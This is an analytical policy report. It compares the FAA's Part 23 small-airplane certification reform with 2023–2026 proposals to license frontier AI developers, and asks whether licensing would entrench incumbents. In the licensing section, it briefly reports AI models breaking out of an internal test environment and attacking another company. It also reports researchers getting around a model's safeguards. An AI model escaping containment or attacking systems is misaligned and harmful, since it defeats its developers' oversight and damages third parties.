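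Other models may make more use of the new limits. In June 2026, AOPA named the GoGetAir G750, which was too heavy for the old category, as a candidate. MiGFlug's *A New Class of Aircraft Just Became Legal* (2026), a post on a flight vendor's blog, names Pipistrel's Voyager trainer. Textron, which owns Cessna, also owns Pipistrel. Judging by these reports, established manufacturers will probably be among the first to use the expanded tier.

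Accident rates for the new aircraft will take years to emerge. If 100 of them each fly 75 hours a year and have the same fatal accident rate as earlier light-sport aircraft, they will have about one fatal accident every four years. Even a doubling of the risk would be hard to detect in a fleet of that size.

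## The 2017 rewrite of the small-airplane standards

The FAA also tried to make the type certificate itself cheaper. On August 30, 2017, Amendment 23-64 replaced most of the detailed design requirements in Part 23 with performance-based rules. The agency hoped this would end the long stagnation in certified designs. Nine years later, only a handful of new airplanes appear to have type certificates under the new rules.

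### From a process study to a federal rule

The FAA began reviewing Part 23 with industry in 2008. The resulting study, finished in 2009, recommended sorting airplanes by performance and complexity instead of weight and engine type, and moving the technical detail into consensus standards. At public meetings the next year, people also asked for relief for simple, entry-level airplanes.

In August 2011 the FAA set up a committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators. In the charter, the FAA (2011) asked it to consider tiers. The lowest tier would cover simple, low-performance airplanes and be the starting point for the others. The committee reported in 2013. Its goal, as Gill quotes it, was "double the safety for half the cost", and it hoped to attract makers of light-sport and experimental aircraft into Part 23. That November, Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization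 Act, which ordered the FAA to write performance-based rules and use consensus standards to explain how a design could meet them.

The FAA published its proposal in March 2016 and received 692 comments, nearly all favorable. Only about 30 came from individuals. The agency issued the final rule that December but delayed its effective date by eight months to train engineers and write guidance.

The FAA's forecast was far more modest than the committee's slogan. In the final rule, the agency estimated total cost savings of $9.9 million and safety benefits of $17.9 million, against costs of $3.9 million. If designing and certifying a four-seat airplane costs about $100 million, as Flying magazine estimated, the expected savings for the whole industry were about a tenth of the cost of one new model. The FAA's estimate may leave out benefits that are hard to price, such as airplanes that nobody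 would otherwise have attempted, but it gave little reason to expect certification costs to halve soon.

### One rule in place of 32

The old Part 23 had 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments and other equipment. According to GAO, the FAA condensed them into one, which requires in general terms that instrument markings be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function.

Before Amendment 64, a company replacing a panel of mechanical dials with an electronic screen could need a special condition, an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety for any requirement that did not suit the screen. Under the amendment, the company begins by choosing a detailed standard as its means of compliance.

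To show that an airplane meets the rules, a company usually uses a consensus standard from ASTM's Committee F44, which writes standards for Part 23 as F37 does for light-sport aircraft. The company may also use the old Part 23 rules, except for stalls, icing and novel features, or write its own standard. The FAA must approve whichever it chooses.

Much of the old detail therefore still exists, but outside the regulations. Gill says F44's first standards were to start from the existing wording of Part 23, with changes for stalls and icing. The advantage is that the details can change faster. According to Gill, federal rulemaking for small airplanes takes almost a decade, while ASTM sometimes revises a standard more than once a year.

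The new rule on stalls, which often lead to a fatal loss of control, is a good example of what a designer gains. A single-engine airplane not certified for aerobatics must not tend to depart hazardously from controlled flight. When Gill gave his presentation, F44 was developing a points system for meeting this requirement. A design would need to earn a set total of points for its stall warning, handling and extra safety features. A company could then offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another, which a list of pass-or-fail maneuvers does not allow.

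### Levels by passengers and speed

Amendment 64 also abolished the old divisions within Part 23, such as utility and commuter airplanes. It assigns each airplane a certification level based on the number of passengers it can carry:

| Level | Maximum passengers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 4 | 10 to 19 |

Each airplane also has a performance level. An airplane is low speed if its maximum operating speed is no more than 250 knots and no more than 0.6 times the speed of sound, and high speed if it exceeds either limit. The overall weight limit remains 19,000 pounds.

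The Cessna SkyCourier, a twin-engine turboprop, falls into two certification levels. The passenger version seats 19 and is level 4. The freighter carries up to 6,000 pounds of cargo but no more than one passenger, so it is level 1, the same as a two-seat trainer. Two engineers from Textron, which owns Cessna, describe the consequences in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World*. For a level 1 airplane, the accepted standard requires takeoff distances only for a normal takeoff. For level 4, the manufacturer must also work out what happens if an engine fails or the pilot abandons the takeoff. Textron used the level 4 data for both versions.

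Scrutiny doesn't always increase with level, though. A level 1 airplane gets more scrutiny for its behavior near a stall, because its pilot may have no training specific to that type. Classifying airplanes by passenger count also leaves out the risk to people on the ground, who would be in as much danger from a 19,000-pound freighter as from a 19,000-pound airliner.

### GAO's audit in 2020

In 2018 Congress told GAO, the Government Accountability Office, to review how the FAA was carrying out the new rules. Auditors interviewed staff at four of the FAA's eight certification offices, which were handling 22 of the 29 projects the agency had identified. They also spoke with 13 manufacturers and four industry associations. By July 2020, almost three years after the rules took effect, the FAA had not approved any new type certificates under them:

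| Type of approval | Completed | In process | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type certificate | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Amended type certificate | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Supplemental type certificate | 11 | 3 | 0 |

The 11 completed projects were all modifications to existing airplanes. A new design can take years to certify, so the lack of completed new designs does not by itself show that the rewrite failed. The figures were estimates, because the FAA's tracking system did not record which version of Part 23 a project used.

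The FAA accepted its first set of F44 standards in May 2018 and then neither accepted nor rejected any others until September 2020, although ASTM published four updates in the meantime. In April 2019, the FAA reassigned the person who coordinated these reviews and gave the work to an employee who already had other duties. One applicant told GAO that it waited two years for the FAA to fully approve its means of compliance. Some FAA staff and companies said that certification could now take longer than under the old rules.

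Reviewers were also unsure how much detail to demand. A single rule might depend on paragraphs in several ASTM standards, and those standards referred to others. The FAA had no document connecting them, so applicants spent considerable time and money making their own. Staff at one office said an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before. Some reviewers and companies also checked designs against the old Part 23, in case a new means of compliance had missed something important. This was a reasonable precaution, but it added work that the rewrite was meant to remove.

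Some reviewers did not know how to record their concerns. The FAA normally tracks a significant problem in a formal document called an issue paper until the applicant and agency resolve it. Managers wanted fewer of these papers, but staff said they had no clear alternative.

The FAA had not decided how to measure whether Amendment 64 improved safety, cut costs or encouraged new technology. Officials said they had too few applications to identify good measures. GAO replied that the agency could at least start tracking review times.

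### What the FAA did about it

GAO made seven recommendations, and its recommendations page now lists all of them as closed and implemented. The FAA supplied the last of the evidence in April 2026.

| GAO asked the FAA to | The FAA's response |
|---|---|
| Assess its resources | A workforce plan, which GAO accepted in 2024 |
| Link ASTM standards to the rules | A table in March 2022 |
| Set procedures for reviewing means of compliance | A guide in June 2022 and a memo on approval authority in April 2023 |
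| Explain when staff need an issue paper | A job aid and flow charts, which GAO received in April 2026 |
| Collect and act on staff feedback | A feedback form in September 2022, along with staff meetings |
| Track Amendment 64 projects | A new field in its notification system, which GAO confirmed in 2024 |
| Measure the effects of the rules | Measures of safety, innovation and review time, which GAO received in March 2025 |

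The FAA had delayed the rules by eight months partly to write guidance, but the guide for reviewers appeared almost five years after the rules took effect. The uncertainty over issue papers lasted even longer. In February 2026, two months before the FAA gave GAO its answer, six senators introduced a bill that would require the agency to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper. Holland & Knight says the bill mainly concerns new kinds of aircraft, such as electric aircraft that take off vertically.

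The underlying problem can remain after a recommendation is closed. The workforce plan, for example, covers certification in general, and the FAA does not track staff time on Amendment 64 separately.

The FAA's measures from March 2025 look encouraging. Approval times had fallen, and the agency had issued no special conditions or exemptions for Amendment 64 airplanes. The lack of special conditions and exemptions is partly a result of the new procedure, which lets an applicant put the same technical requirements into its means of compliance. Gill notes that companies can reuse the old special conditions for digital engine controls this way. The drop in approval times is better evidence, though some of it could reflect easier projects. The FAA told GAO that very few of these airplanes were in service and that it would probably be "quite some time" before it could analyze safety trends.

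### Which airplanes have earned certificates

There appears to be no published total of type certificates under Amendment 64. Two airplanes definitely have one, and a third probably does.

The SkyCourier was the first, in March 2022. The Textron engineers say the amendment was already out when the company applied, so the process took at most a little over five years. Writing the certification plan alone took more than 18 months. The FAA published its table linking standards to rules in the month it certified the airplane, and its guide for reviewers three months later. Textron therefore had to work out much of the process without either document, while later applicants could use both.

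The second is the P-Mentor, a two-seat airplane from the Italian manufacturer Tecnam. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. A00067IB* (2024) gives an application date of August 12, 2022, and an approval date of May 7, 2024, about 21 months later. But the FAA was validating an earlier European certification, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a new American design would take.

BRM Aero's Bristell B23, which also had European approval, is probably the third. FLYER's *Bristell B23 Gains FAA Type Certification* dates its American certificate to September 9, 2025. Amendment 64 applies to every application for a new type certificate filed after August 30, 2017, so the B23 should count unless BRM Aero applied before then.

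The P-Mentor and B23, with engines of about 100 horsepower, are the sort of simple airplane the committee wanted to bring into Part 23. The 2025 light-sport rule may undo some of that progress. The P-Mentor has two seats and weighs 1,587 pounds at takeoff, so a similar airplane could probably now qualify as light-sport and skip the type certificate.

None of these three airplanes came from an American start-up, but several newer companies are trying to certify their own. Otto Aerospace applied in September 2025 to certify a business jet, the Phantom 3500, under Amendment 64. According to AVweb's *Otto Aerospace Sets Certification Basis For Phantom 3500*, the company has agreed with the FAA on which rules apply, has a firm order for 300 jets and plans to have the jet in service by 2030. *FAA Awards Certification Basis for Electra’s ‘Ultra Short’ Hybrid-Electric Aircraft* (Daleo, 2026) reports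 that Electra reached the same kind of agreement in July 2026 for its EL9, a nine-seat airplane that needs very little runway (Norris, *Electra Takes Another Step Toward FAA Certification*). Both companies still have to do most of the work of proving compliance.

### Bye Aerospace's eFlyer

Bye Aerospace, whose eFlyer 2 is a two-seat electric trainer, started earlier. Its chief executive told Aerospace Testing International that the company had worked with the FAA on certifying electric aircraft since 2016.

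In 2019 Bye aimed to certify the airplane in 2021, but by November 2020 it expected approval by the end of 2022. AIN (2025) reports that the program instead stalled that year and that the chief financial officer blamed "an extraordinarily challenging funding environment." Flying Magazine's *Bye Aerospace Nears Key Approvals for eFlyer 2* later reported that the FAA had approved 15 of the company's 16 compliance and certification plans.

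The FAA cleared Bye Aerospace's eFlyer 2 for flight testing in September 2026, according to *Bye eFlyer 2 Gets FAA Special Airworthiness Certificate* (Godlewski, 2026). The special airworthiness certificate covers uses such as research and development but does not approve the design for production. Bye Aerospace has orders for more than 1,000 aircraft. It aims to make its first deliveries in 2028, seven years after the original certification date, according to Aviation Week's *Bye Aerospace Shifts Production Strategy Ahead Of 2026 First Flight*.

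Bye describes money as the main obstacle. This deserves some weight because a start-up that misses deadlines has a strong incentive to blame its regulator instead, though it also has to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its airplane. Money and certification are also hard to separate, since investors are less likely to fund an airplane without knowing when it will be legal to sell, and the company can't do the tests that would settle the date without funding.

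### Who writes the standards, and what it costs to take part

F44 includes manufacturers, industry groups, aviation experts, the FAA and foreign regulators. Its members write standards and vote on them, and the FAA then decides which to accept. The Textron engineers describe a 2022 notice in which the FAA declined to accept the 2019 edition of the stall standard for general use because the agency lacked experience with one new method. In the same notice, the FAA encouraged applicants to propose that method anyway, which the engineers admitted had confused them.

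The largest burden of taking part is probably staff time. F44 has so many subcommittees that the FAA, which also had budget concerns, could not send everyone who should have attended. A start-up with a dozen engineers would find it even harder to cover them all. Those who attend learn about revised standards early. One FAA employee told GAO that he could approve revised standards promptly because he had followed them in committee. An engineer from an established manufacturer gets the same early knowledge, as well as a vote.

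Companies that stay away still have to pay to read the standards. Anyone can read Part 23 for free, but ASTM's standards are under copyright. The Textron engineers warn that a manufacturer needs permission to quote them in its certification documents and can't just email a copy to a supplier or an FAA office. Everyone involved needs a subscription. Subscriptions cost little compared with certifying an airplane, and understanding the standards is much harder than paying for them. Some of Textron's teams reread a standard three or four times before they realized that it required a flight test.

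The evidence shows that established firms can follow and influence the process more easily, but it doesn't prove that they have used F44 to keep out competitors. The committee's first standards were largely the old federal rules, and the FAA can reject later ones.

### Negotiation costs or a shortage of FAA staff

Flexible rules may have caused the slow start by favoring companies that can afford long negotiations over how to comply. Or the FAA may have had too few trained people to run the new system, regardless of who applied.

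The evidence points mainly to the FAA as the cause of delays in the first five years. The agency went more than two years without ruling on new standards, and its reviewers lacked basic guidance. Even Textron, with long experience and a large engineering staff, struggled. Approval times fell after the FAA published its table and guide, as we would expect if its capacity had been the problem.

But the same delay can hurt a small firm much more than a large one. Suppose a start-up employs 50 engineers at a cost of $150,000 each per year. A two-year wait costs it $15 million before it has sold an airplane, which is more than the FAA expected the rewrite to save the whole industry. A company like Textron can move its engineers to another project and keep selling its existing models. A shortage of reviewers can therefore entrench incumbents even if the FAA treats every applicant alike.

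Grandfathering still lets an established manufacturer modifying an existing airplane choose between the older rules and Amendment 64, which a newcomer with a new design must use.

The argument about negotiation costs is strongest for novel designs. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA accepted another set of ASTM standards, with changes covering stall behavior, structures and electrical systems. The FAA states in its current list of accepted means of compliance that they are for traditional airplanes and that novel designs require separate evaluation. When the FAA (2025) accepted the previous year's edition, it gave pilotless and vertical-takeoff airplanes as examples of designs that might need their own means of compliance. Although the reform aimed to encourage innovation, the maker of a conventional turboprop can use a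 ready-made standard, while the maker of a novel design may have to write one and persuade the FAA to accept it.

An aircraft's novelty may matter more than the size of the company. Tecnam got a conventional trainer certified in 21 months, though its European certificate helped. Flexible rules can also help innovators. A company developing a vertical-takeoff aircraft told GAO that Amendment 64 had let it pursue certification sooner, and that without such rules it would have gone to another country first.

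The new system also makes it harder for one company to learn from another. The FAA used to publish special conditions, so a competitor could see what the agency had required, whereas a company's means of compliance is proprietary. The Textron engineers say that each manufacturer must produce a public summary, but FAA staff still worried that firms that modify airplanes would struggle to find out how the original maker had complied. Modifying airplanes under supplemental type certificates is one of the cheaper ways into the certified market, so this secrecy could protect the original manufacturers. Means of compliance had always been proprietary, as FAA officials pointed out, but the old regulations were detailed enough for an outsider to infer much of what the manufacturer had done.

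On September 30, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked whether the FAA could "move faster" in certifying aircraft and warned that the United States might fall behind China. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*, gives two delayed Boeing airliners as examples. The 737 MAX 7 received its certificate in August after more than eight years, and the 777X is more than five years behind schedule. Neither falls under Part 23, and these figures don't separate the FAA's delays from Boeing's. But they suggest that even a company with ample money and experience can wait a long time for certification.

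In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write frequently granted exemptions, special conditions and equivalent-safety findings into the airliner regulations. This would leave manufacturers less freedom than Amendment 64 gives makers of small airplanes, but newcomers could read and use the results of earlier negotiations instead of negotiating again.

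## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

Like a type certificate, a license for frontier AI would require government approval before the developer could proceed. No federal statute requires such a license. Senators, researchers and the head of OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023, but most of the measures under consideration in Washington in late 2026 would let a developer release a model without prior approval. Critics have long said that licensing would mainly protect the large companies that proposed it. Those companies have now lobbied on enough actual measures to test that claim.

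### What an applicant would have to show

A license could cover training, the developer's own use of the finished model, or release to customers. No proposal specifies the evidence required at every stage, so this table combines the requirements in the main proposals with what a developer could know at each stage.

| Permission to | Evidence the developer could submit |
|---|---|
| Train a model | Planned computing power and data, security of the data center, results from earlier or smaller models |
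| Use it internally | Tests of the finished model for dangerous abilities, proof that the company can contain it, rules for staff access |
| Release it | Results of attacks on its safeguards, an outside evaluator's report, a plan for handling incidents |

Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* summarizes a Senate bill under which federal evaluators would examine a system's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They could also red-team the model, attacking it to find weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) proposes a policy framework, mainly for the federal government, that would require large developers to publish a risk report every six months and a description of each major new model's abilities and test results. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted versions, question the company and publish a review.

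A license to train is the hardest to base on evidence, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator would have to judge the developer instead, by its security and how its earlier models behaved. A new company would have no record of earlier models to submit, unlike a company that has already built several frontier models.

A license that applied only at release would miss some serious risks. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. A release rule would not have prevented an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had not released one of the models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI explains in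 *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

Regulators have the best evidence about a model when it is ready for release, but by then the developer has already paid for the training and loses money while it waits for approval. Approval is also harder to reverse for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them and the company can't recall those copies, whereas it can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers. A cautious regulator would therefore want stronger proof before approving an open-weight release.

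### The proposals of 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He also wanted outside audits and safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and asked senators not to burden small companies or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

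That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for regulating the most advanced models through safety standards and registration and reporting requirements. Governments could enforce the standards by punishing violations afterward or by requiring a license to deploy a model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The paper reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and warned that licensing could raise barriers to entry. Several of the 24 researchers who wrote it worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gave critics a reason to be suspicious.

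The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published their framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Under the framework, an independent body would have licensed developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

The two senators introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this pre-market approval. That term slightly overstates the requirement, because developers would have to submit to testing but wouldn't have to pass. The results would go back to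 the developer and help the energy secretary recommend, within 360 days, a permanent system that could include licensing.

After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that his chamber would not act before the election.

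### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." A developer may ask for that decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and help the government choose those partners.

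The industry still cared about the length of the window. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If a model has one year on the market before a better one replaces it, a 90-day wait takes up about 25 percent of that year, a 30-day wait 8 percent and a 14-day wait 4 percent. The company would lose less time if it could finish its own testing during the wait.

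The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The FAA also writes and applies its own airworthiness rules, but applicants can read them first.

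*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form." The government soon used another means of control. In mid-June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

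At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse to cooperate once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. This approval process was closer to licensing than anything in the order, and it had no published standard.

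Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. According to Gao, only companies at an August 4 meeting were to learn the details. More than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. A newcomer that wasn't invited can't read the rules its model may have to meet, whereas a start-up airplane maker can at least buy ASTM's standards. The framework excludes open-weight models for now, so some newcomers avoid the tests.

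### Powers to stop a model

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters had reported. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

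The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Four days later, nobody had published the bill's text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

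A slow regulator delays a product's release if the product needs a license, but if the government only has the power to block products, they go on sale unless it stops them. A power to block is therefore much easier on a start-up that can't wait long for approval, but it relies on the government to notice a danger in time. If Congress also required testing before release, as Klobuchar seemed to want, the two systems would be harder to tell apart.

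*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no sponsor, would sort models by danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

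Under the framework, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models during development. The framework compares them with the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants, which need a charter or license before they can open. AI developers would not need a license, since the framework has no step where they must wait for approval. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need independent testing before deployment, but that is closer to a condition of selling to the government than to a license.

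The agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels. The FAA had decades of experience certifying airplanes, yet it took almost five years after its Part 23 rewrite to give reviewers a guide to the new procedure.

The simplest way to identify a license is to ask what a developer may do if the government takes no action:

| Proposal | If the government does nothing | License? |
|---|---|---|
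| Altman, 2023 | The developer must wait | Yes |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer must wait | Yes |
| S. 2938, 2025 | It may release the model once it has joined the testing program | In part |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | It may release the model | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | It may release the model | No |
| Lieu–Moran bill, July 2026 | It may release the model | No |
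| Senate draft, September 2026 | It may release the model | No, as reported |
| Hazard-level framework, 2026 | It may release the model | No |

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a way to shut down the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Ignoring the order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency could seek to stop a developer from deploying further models, but only after a specific violation, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

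### The case for requiring permission

Supporters of licensing argue that lawsuits are not enough to deal with irreversible harms. No company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, as it might for a defective product, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the damages would exceed everything it owns. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a model can spread quickly once others have its weights. If so, intervention is useful mainly before a model is released.

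A license also makes the developer produce the evidence, including any test results required for approval. The developer knows far more about its model than the government does, and under a veto it may have little reason to look hard for faults that could stop a sale. A binding rule can also help a company that wants to be careful but fears losing customers to a faster rival, because the rival has to wait too.

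A newer argument for licensing draws on the events of June 2026. The government has already restricted models without a licensing law, so the practical choice may be between written rules and improvised orders. Gao reports that five Democratic senators complained to the White House that companies needed clear, transparent rules instead of changing temporary directives. The senators asked for legislation without specifying a license, but a license with published criteria would answer their complaint.

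The examiners could still miss the danger. The Beech Bonanza's tail kept failing in flight for decades, even though the aircraft had a type certificate.

### The case that licensing would entrench incumbents

In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. Licensing might restrain a few large companies today, but it would become harder to enforce as more people could afford to build equally capable models. They argue that it would also concentrate the market in the meantime. If thousands of products run on the same few models, an attack that works on one model can work on all the products that use it. They would rather strengthen the defenses of the systems that attackers target, such as computer networks.

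Supporters of licensing can accept that controls on a given ability won't last and still want the delay. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window," in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. A license that held back dangerous models for even a year or two could be worth having if people used the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about shared weaknesses is harder to answer, because they see market concentration as a safety problem as well as an economic one.

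Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer, which its maker can't guarantee against misuse, and would regulate harmful uses instead of development. His main worry is that licensing would concentrate power. If only licensed companies may hold the most capable models, their staff can use the full models while everyone else gets whatever limited products the companies choose to sell. Licensing internal use and stationing examiners inside companies would reduce that advantage, but the public still wouldn't have the models.

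Guha and colleagues, who warned that licensing could entrench large firms, also doubt that a government could run such a system well. The regulator would need reliable safety tests and enough experts to judge the results. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist." It recommends public funding for evaluators, and possibly licensing them rather than developers. A regulator with too few experts also harms competition. The FAA's shortage of staff and guidance delayed applicants under the new Part 23, and large manufacturers were better able to withstand the delay.

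The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the Food and Drug Administration, examined the comparison between AI and drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). A drug is a fixed chemical that a company can test on a defined group of patients. An AI model is less clearly defined, because its developer keeps updating it and other firms adapt it and build it into their own products. Its harms are also uncertain in a way that a trial can't easily measure. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly, but they don't permanently rule out an approval system. Better tests and experience with milder rules could make approval more workable.

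Carpenter's earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004), bears more directly on entrenchment. It uses a mathematical model of drug approval to show that a regulator can favor older and larger producers without intending to. An agency that worries about approving something dangerous will move faster when it knows the applicant. A frontier AI regulator would have the same reason to trust a company whose last five models it had examined. Publishing the criteria and setting deadlines for decisions would help, but newcomers would still lack a track record.

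### Did incumbents lobby for a license?

In September 2026, Trump asked on social media when anyone had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to capture theory, leaders welcome a rule when it will hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. The theory predicts that the biggest developers will campaign for a binding licensing requirement and smaller ones will fight it.

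Incumbents disagreed about licensing in 2023. Like OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft supported licenses for highly capable models, and it also supported them for the data centers that run those models. IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators.

By 2025 OpenAI, one of the incumbents, had changed its position and was resisting binding rules. In March it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield developers from state laws. In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state AI laws.

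Developers' positions diverged further in 2026. According to Gao, OpenAI wanted a single national standard to replace state laws, and Google favored an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Anthropic went furthest, supporting mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In February, it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory security requirements and for public bodies able to test models before deployment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked for a license that would require approval of every covered model before release.

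Opponents of restrictions on models also make arguments about competition. A coalition that includes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defends open-weight models and warns that early limits on models would leave the market to a few closed companies. The warning may be right, but these three members are among the largest companies in the world. Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, so it profits from wider development. Microsoft had supported licensing three years earlier.

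Small developers' views are less well documented. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many start-ups, says it speaks for "little tech" and wants the law to regulate uses of AI rather than its development. But the firm has large stakes in AI companies, so its position is imperfect evidence of what developers without such a backer want. Solender reports that in September 2026 two House members announced a caucus for AI small businesses, partly to include them in discussions of AI policy. This suggests that they had little part in those discussions before.

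The evidence counts against the claim that leading labs spent 2025 and 2026 trying to get a license enacted to keep out rivals. OpenAI fought licensing after proposing it, and some industry officials wanted to cut even a voluntary review to two weeks. The evidence fits much better with another kind of capture, in which incumbents help write light rules for themselves. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has warned of this danger, according to Biometric Update. A secret framework that the government reviews with the leading companies gives her warning some support.

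Skeptics of Anthropic's motives can reply that a company may support strict rules because it expects to meet them more easily than others. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most small firms would be exempt, but a well-funded challenger would exceed the spending threshold before it had much revenue. Defenders can answer that Anthropic's own models would face every requirement, and that a firm spending $1 billion a year can afford an evaluator far more easily than a small airplane maker can afford a type certificate.

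A license could entrench the companies regardless of their motives. Carpenter's model predicts an advantage for familiar applicants even if every incumbent opposed the law. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting small developers, or by scaling duties to a developer's size as the House's FRONTIER Act would. But a company that grew large enough to compete at the frontier would lose its exemption and have to apply for its first license while competing with rivals the regulator already knows.

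## AI duties scaled to the size of the developer

A law can spare small AI developers much of the cost of regulation by giving them fewer duties. The fullest American attempt is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes cosponsor Scott Franklin's reason for the tiers, that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

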